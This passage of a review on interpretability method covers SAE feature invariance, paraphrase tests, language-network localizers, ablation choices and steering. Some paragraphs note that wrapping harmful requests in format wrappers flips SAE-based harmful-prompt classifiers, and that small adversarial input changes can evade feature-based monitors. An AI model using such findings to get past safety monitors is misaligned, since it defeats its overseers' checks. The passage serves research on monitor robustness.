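Changing the order of the code also shows a limit of the invariance. In a dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the eyes, and no nose feature was active. When Tarng and colleagues moved the nose after the eyes, a nose feature appeared. The two drawings should look the same as long as the nose and eyes don't overlap, so the model's features missed a nose that was there in the first version. This happened because a model that processes tokens in order has less evidence of a face when the nose comes early.

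Moving the eyes of a face to the top of the SVG code also stopped the eye feature from activating, but this result is harder to interpret. An SVG viewer paints later shapes over earlier ones, so a filled face would cover any eyes that came before it, and the move would change the picture as well as the code.

Features also gave false alarms. When Tarng and colleagues moved the curves for a dog's mouth away from its eyes, a "mouth" feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 became most active on the dog's red collar. A rounded red rectangle near the eyes could be a mouth in another drawing, so the model may have reasonably interpreted the collar as one. If so, the name "mouth" fits the model's interpretation of the shape better than what the shape depicts.

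Steering showed that some features also affect what the model draws. Weakening a "say smile" feature turned a smile into a frown in both SVG and ASCII art, and strengthening a "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers. Steering worked better with features that promoted a word than with features that responded to it. These are selected examples, and Tarng and colleagues did not estimate how often features carry over from prose to drawings.

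A feature that responds to both text and images also doesn't imply that the model processes the two in the same way. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) found that models that take both images and text use different components for the image and text versions of equivalent tasks. Swapping the components that handled the question and produced the answer between the two versions didn't hurt performance, but swapping those that handled the image or text itself did. A model may therefore activate a shared feature through separate processing of text and images.

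### Paraphrases and reworded prompts

Paraphrase tests are easier to run at scale. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) looked for features that respond to personality traits, using 500 pairs of contrasting texts for each trait. To check that the features did not depend on particular wording, a language model paraphrased every text. All five selected features still passed the study's test, but some passed much more convincingly than others:

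| Trait | Active on texts with the trait | Active on contrasting texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 70% | 4% | 17 |
| Agreeableness | 45% | 13% | 3.5 |
| Extraversion | 89% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Neuroticism | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Openness | 42% | 23% | 1.8 |

The ratio is a version of L/G in which contrasting texts replace random ones. The conscientiousness feature is a good detector by this measure. The openness feature misses more than half of the texts with the trait and is active on nearly a quarter of those without it, so passing the test is weak evidence for its label.

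Without a comparison to mismatched texts, survival rates can make features look more invariant than they are. Huang and colleagues found that 69% of the features active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase, but about 45% also stayed active on a mismatched paraphrase with a different meaning. Features active on at least half of all texts survived paraphrasing at least 95% of the time, and many of them would also have been active on an unrelated text.

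Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant sentences, putting the request inside a format wrapper, or making small edits to the request's punctuation and words. They compared activations at the same point in the original request and looked for features that changed in the same direction in at least four of five versions. Adding text or a wrapper around the request produced larger consistent changes than the small edits in all 27 autoencoders they tested.

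These changes recurred in new versions of the prompts, where the selected features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from the same pool. They also changed between 4.2% and 9.5% of the decisions made by two simple classifiers that used the features to detect harmful prompts. Returning about 20 features to their original values corrected 72% of the resulting errors.

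Mei and Ma's results could occur even if the features were labeled correctly. If a wrapper presents a request as a data file, a feature for data files should become active. The classifier makes a mistake if it then treats the request as less harmful. To tell whether an error comes from the labels or from how the classifier uses the features, researchers would have to check whether each feature that changed represents the request or its wrapper.

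Features are less robust to deliberate attacks. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for tiny changes to the input that would alter which features were active. They found such changes in most settings, while the model's own activity hardly changed, which suggests that the weakness is in the autoencoder. The worst case matters when someone is trying to evade a monitor, but searching for it doesn't estimate how often features fail on ordinary text.

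### What can make a feature look invariant

Names, numbers and code often pass through translation unchanged. A French translation of an English article about the Golden Gate Bridge will contain "San Francisco" and probably "1937", the year it opened. A feature for either token would respond to both articles and might look as if it represented the bridge in two languages.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested for this problem by taking the tokens that most activated each candidate "reasoning" feature and inserting a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. Inserting these tokens significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

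That range includes features with only a weak increase. A partial response could also be legitimate, because a word such as "therefore" is some evidence of reasoning. But "reasoning" is the wrong label if a few inserted words produce the full response, even if many texts about reasoning also activate the feature.

A feature can also pass because its meaning is too broad. One for famous landmarks would respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in every language and in photographs. To tell such a feature from a true bridge feature, researchers need to vary meaning and form separately. The invented results below show how three features would differ:

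| Passages | Bridge feature | "San Francisco" token feature | Landmark feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the bridge, in French, without English names | 85% | 2% | 90% |
| About other landmarks, in French | 3% | 2% | 90% |
| About cooking, with "San Francisco" inserted | 2% | 95% | 2% |

Only the first feature has a high value in the first row and low values in the other two rows. All three features could have passed a test that used only ordinary French articles about the bridge.

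Choosing examples after seeing the activations makes chance matches likely. In a dictionary of a million features that are each active on 0.03% of tokens, each feature has about a 3% chance of being active somewhere in a 100-token passage. Even if features were independent, about 26 of them would be active in all three of any three unrelated passages. Someone who searched for a feature shared by an English paragraph, a Chinese paragraph and an SVG drawing could find one of these and invent a label that fits all three. Testing the label on new examples, with the languages and formats chosen in advance, would show that the match was a coincidence.

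Researchers should also make changes to the input that ought to stop the feature from activating. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports rewrites that each targeted one feature, and gives the change in that feature's activation on a scale where 1 means complete removal. For a feature described as punctuation at the ends of sentences, the change was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.15 for the other active features. For one described as complex sentences with punctuation or conjunctions, it was only 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the others. Either the rewrites left the sentences complex or the feature responds to something else, and someone would have to read the rewrites to find out which.

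## Language-selective units and what happens when they are removed

A unit can respond to its concept in every language and format without affecting anything the system does. Testing whether it has an effect requires an intervention, such as removing it. Strokes and injuries sometimes destroy brain areas that scans identify as selective for language, so neurologists have seen the effects of removal in people. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) took the test used to find those areas, adapted it to language models, and switched off the units it identified.

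### The functional localizer

Functional MRI measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, each containing many neurons. The exact location of the areas that process language varies between people, so researchers find them in each person with a functional localizer. The person reads sentences and lists of non-words such as "ot momp vo detlerence". Researchers subtract the response to the non-words from the response to the sentences and keep the places where the difference is largest. Most are in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere, and they respond much less to arithmetic or music.

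Subtracting the response to non-word lists from the response to sentences leaves the effects of both real words and grammar. A further test separates these effects by adding scrambled real words, which have no grammar, and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. The language areas respond most to ordinary sentences, less to these two conditions, and least to non-word lists.

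Damage to the brain's language areas impairs language but leaves arithmetic, general reasoning and the ability to work out what other people believe largely intact. These spared abilities are evidence that the areas are selective for language, since damage that made people worse at everything would impair language too. The best evidence of selectivity is a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs language and spares reasoning, and damage to another does the reverse.

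### The localizer in 18 language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 non-word lists from the human experiments. Their units were the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 such units. For each one, they compared the activations at the last token with Welch's t:

t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/240 + s_N²/240)

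Here m_S and m_N are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, and s_S and s_N are the corresponding standard deviations. The 1% of units with the highest t became the model's "language network". Selecting a fixed percentage of units will produce a network in any model, even an untrained one, so further tests are needed to justify the name.

The two sets of stimuli were not perfectly matched. The researchers cut every item to 12 tokens, and models usually split non-words into more tokens than ordinary words, so many non-word lists probably ended in the middle of a non-word. Some of the selected units may therefore respond to whether the last token completes a word. On new material, however, the units responded to the four conditions much as the human language areas do, and they responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences.

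AlKhamissi and colleagues then set the selected units to zero in ten of the models. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen units. The table averages the published scores over the ten models and three benchmarks, two of which test grammar and one broader language understanding:

| Share of units removed | Average score without language-selective units | Average score without random units |
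|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 73 |
| 0.125% | 61 | 73 |
| 0.25% | 56 | 73 |
| 0.5% | 48 | 73 |
| 1% | 45 | 71 |

In one of the grammar benchmarks, the model chooses which of two sentences is acceptable, so guessing gives 50%. Llama-2-13B fell from 85% to 51% when the top 1% of its language-selective units were removed. In EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), AlKhamissi said that probably fewer than 100 units, or about 1%, are crucial. But 1% is between 368 and 2,048 units in these models. A figure near 100 better fits the smallest lesion, which removed between 46 and 256 units.

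The experiment shows that the selected units matter far more than typical ones, but it doesn't show a dissociation between language and thought. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand any task given in words, so they could not test whether its reasoning survived. In the EPFL article, Martin Schrimpf, another of the researchers, compared the models to stroke patients. He thought the models could probably still do everything besides language, but noted that the team hadn't tested this.

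### Localizers for reasoning and for other people's beliefs

Two other human localizers worked less well. One contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find the "multiple demand" network, which is active in many kinds of difficult task. The other is for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, and contrasts stories about someone's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story involve wrong information, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind.

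AlKhamissi and colleagues tried each localizer on ten models. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in only three models for reasoning and four for theory of mind. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 82% to 77%, while removing random units lowered it to 47%.

The Phi-3.5-Mini results show how a lesion can look like the loss of an ability. After the lesion, the model's accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 51% to 18%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on true-belief questions rose from 86% to 98%. The model had probably started to name the object's current location regardless of what the character knew. Removing random units had almost the same effect. Someone who tested only false-belief questions and skipped the random control could easily have concluded that they had found the theory-of-mind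 units.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated these two tests on 11 language models and five models that also take images. It used three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three for mathematics and related reasoning. Removing the top 1% of units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than removing random units on any benchmark. Removing the units from the arithmetic localizer also reduced theory-of-mind accuracy more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

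Removing the *least* active units did the most damage on one of the mathematics benchmarks, possibly because activations in the residual stream can be negative. The "lowest" activations may therefore be large negative values, and setting those to zero is a big change.

The theory-of-mind localizer used only ten stories of each kind. This is enough to find the network in a human brain, but a model has far more units, so more of them will stand out by chance. According to *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), neuroscientists have also found the same brain region with different materials, including economic games and stories about moral intent. Jamaa and colleagues suggest a similar approach for models, in which only units that respond in more than one contrast are kept.

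### What happens when a unit is set to zero

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) question the language result too. They point out that some units in language models have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Even storing these outliers imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. They argue that a localizer based on differences in activation tends to select outliers, and that setting them to zero would damage the model even if they had nothing to do with language.

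The first part of this argument needs a qualification, because t doesn't depend on scale. If all of a unit's activations become 20 times as large, so does their spread, and t stays the same. But an outlier can still rank highly if its value is large and steady. The table compares two invented units, each with a standard deviation of 1:

| Unit | Average for sentences | Average for non-words | t | Change when set to zero during a sentence |
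|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and steady | 50 | 49 | 11.0 | 50 |
| Small | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Only 1 of the large unit's 50 points of activation distinguishes sentences from non-words. Zeroing the unit removes all 50 and puts it in a state it never otherwise enters. The control used random units that were not matched for size, so the comparison can't rule out that this disruption, rather than the loss of the language-selective signal, causes the effect.

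In Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5% of units lowered the average score only from 69.7 to 68.9, but removing a random 1% lowered it to 60.3. The scores of 68.9 and 60.3 are each averages over three random sets. If two of the 1% sets lowered the score only as much as the 0.5% sets did, the third must have lowered it to about 43, close to the 38 that resulted from removing the language units. That third set may have included a unit that is essential to the model but not among the most language-selective.

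Zero is an arbitrary value to a model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts it, and there are several alternatives:

| Method | Replacement for the unit's activation | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of inputs | Whatever is the same for all those inputs |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a different input | The same, using a value that really occurs |
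| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the model the lowest error | As much performance as any constant can |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. The choice of inputs therefore determines what the ablation tests. If the mean is taken only over sentences, the ablated units still signal that the input is a sentence. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces activations with the constant that harms the model's performance least, instead of an arbitrary one.

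Zeroing units can do less damage than fixing them at their mean, as Morcos and colleagues found in a vision network. Their units passed through ReLU, so exact zeros were probably more common than values near the mean. A sparse autoencoder feature is also zero on most tokens, so switching it off is less disruptive than zeroing part of the residual stream. Even so, having no active Arabic feature during an Arabic passage may be an unusual state for the model.

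### Testing for a language network in other ways

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, small parts of a model that can perform a task when the rest is disrupted. To find a circuit for subject-verb agreement, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and replaced activity outside the candidate circuit with activity from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit was sufficient. They required each circuit to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance.

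They did this for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as agreement, and five tested its use, such as recalling a capital city. The circuits for a typical pair of form tasks shared 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a form task paired with a use task. This is little support for a single language network. However, circuits for form tasks performed other form tasks better than they performed use tasks, so different connections may serve similar functions.

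Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer separation in six larger models. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each with pairs of nearly identical problems that have different answers. Each neuron's score for a task was the difference in its activation between the two problems, multiplied by how strongly the model's answer depended on that activation. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair, and measured the loss of accuracy on every other task:

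| Domain from which the neurons came | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The overall averages were 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it supplies about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the within-domain average to about 19%, still far above the 2.5% across domains.

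Models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly kept their reasoning, and removing physical-reasoning neurons had the reverse effect. The earlier work lacked this double dissociation. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results, so the dissociation doesn't depend on one replacement value. But Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. The study therefore supports specialization in large models but doesn't show that a contrast in activation is a good way to find it.

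The effect of removing language-selective units can depend on how their importance is measured. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to English or Chinese in 17 models. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 models, removing the English units did not clearly affect English more than Chinese. With another measure of importance, the asymmetry between the languages reversed. The results supported only the general claim that most models have some language-specific structure.

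*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to guide a direct search for lesions that produce the symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Across 11 models and two tasks, it found lesions that caused the broken grammar of Broca's aphasia in 15 of 22 cases and the incoherent speech of Wernicke's aphasia in 17. Because the search selected lesions by their symptoms, these results show that models can fail in these ways, but not that the removed parts were specialized for grammar or meaning.

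### Selective but unimportant units in vision networks

Several years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had found that selective units were often no more important than others. They scored each unit's selectivity with the class-conditional index later known as CCMAS, removed the unit, and measured how much the network's error rose. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to raise the error less.

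Depth may explain part of the negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. Selectivity rose from early to late layers while the damage fell, so combining the layers would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, the relationship was negative mainly in the early layers and absent in the later ones. High selectivity never reliably identified important units.

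Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50%. A loss of 50 percentage points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.14 points.

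Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will always do badly by chance. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 10 of the 200 test images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. The worst class would typically lose about 4 percentage points of accuracy. The losses for beds and waterfalls are much larger, and they occur in the classes that the units' labels predict. Zhou and colleagues found that more selective units tended to cause larger losses in their worst-affected class, but they also confirmed that selectivity did not predict a large loss in overall accuracy.

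### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed selective units to learn the task. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training loss to

prediction error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In ResNet18, a network trained on 200 classes of small photographs, ordinary training (α = 0) gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity was 0.12, about a third of its original value, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

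Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 in a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by only 2%. They concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

The network could have met the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units, which matters here because language-model features are such combinations. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most class-selective combination of units. In most layers, that combination became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, its selectivity hardly changed. The experiment shows that networks can work without selective neurons, but it is much weaker evidence that they can work without selective combinations of units near the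 output.

Both results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. A network that learned to recognise bedrooms using a bed unit may depend on that unit, even if it could have learned to recognise them without one. Timing may also matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity was important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data).

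### When other units compensate

Ablation can also underestimate a unit's importance because other parts of the model may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another attention layer's effect on the answer increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for the loss of single attention heads across ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied widely.

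A patient may recover over months as the brain changes. A model's compensation happens while it processes the same input, with no change to its weights. Some of it may not be repair at all, according to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). A later component may already have been working against the removed one, and removing its target also removes the opposition. Suppose component A normally adds 4 to the score of the right answer:

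| Situation | Score with A | Score without A | Apparent effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other component reacts to A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A backup adds 1.5 when A is missing | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| An opponent subtracts 1.5 when A is present | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The last two rows show the same apparent effect, but only one includes a backup. A small effect from removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit does nothing. Removing the unit along with its likely substitutes is a better test. Researchers can also distinguish the two cases by measuring the later components before and after the ablation.

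### Lesions, stimulation and steering

Ablation can remove exactly one unit from a model, which is more precise than the disruptions researchers can study in human brains. A stroke damages whatever tissue loses its blood supply, and that tissue rarely matches one functional network. Magnetic stimulation through the skull can temporarily disrupt a healthy person's brain, but only over a fairly large area.

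Neuroscientists also test cells by activating them. In microstimulation, a weak current through an electrode makes nearby cells fire. If those cells represent upward motion, the current should make an animal more likely to report upward motion. The equivalent in a language model is steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the model's activity and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's label. Microstimulation activates a mixture of neighbouring cells and passing nerve fibres, whereas steering changes one chosen direction by a known amount.

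Steering strength matters because steering a feature strongly enough can have effects that the feature never normally has. Directions in a model are often only nearly perpendicular. Suppose a later neuron responds to a direction that has a cosine of 0.1 with the steered feature's direction, and becomes active when its input exceeds 1. At the feature's normal maximum of 8, the neuron's input is 0.8 and it stays inactive. At six times that strength, the multiple used for the synonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the input is 4.8 and the neuron becomes active. The output may then change because of a concept unrelated to the feature's label.

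Researchers can check for this by steering at several strengths, including some within the feature's normal range, and comparing the results with those from random directions of the same length. If the predicted effect appears only far above the normal maximum, the direction can control the output, but the model may not normally use it that way. The experiment that substituted character counts in Haiku avoided this problem by inserting average activity from real text.

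### Reading a causal test beside a selectivity score

Unlike a selectivity score, a causal test can distinguish a feature that the model uses from one that merely accompanies something else, if the researcher states in advance which outputs should change and which should not. For an Arabic feature, the researcher might expect ablation to make the model much worse at predicting Arabic but hardly any worse at predicting Russian or computer code. If the model became much worse at all three, that would suggest that the ablation had broken something general, however selectively the feature responded to Arabic.

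Ablation can't measure a feature's recall. Switching off a feature changes nothing at a token where it was already inactive, so the test can't show which Arabic tokens the feature missed. A large effect on Arabic doesn't establish precision either, because the feature may also be active and useful to the model on text in other scripts.

Some uses of a feature do not require it to have a causal role. A monitor for dangerous requests could work well with a feature that the model never uses, as long as its precision and recall stay high on new requests. Someone who wants to prevent dangerous answers by switching a feature off needs to know that the model depends on it and that no other component will take over its role.
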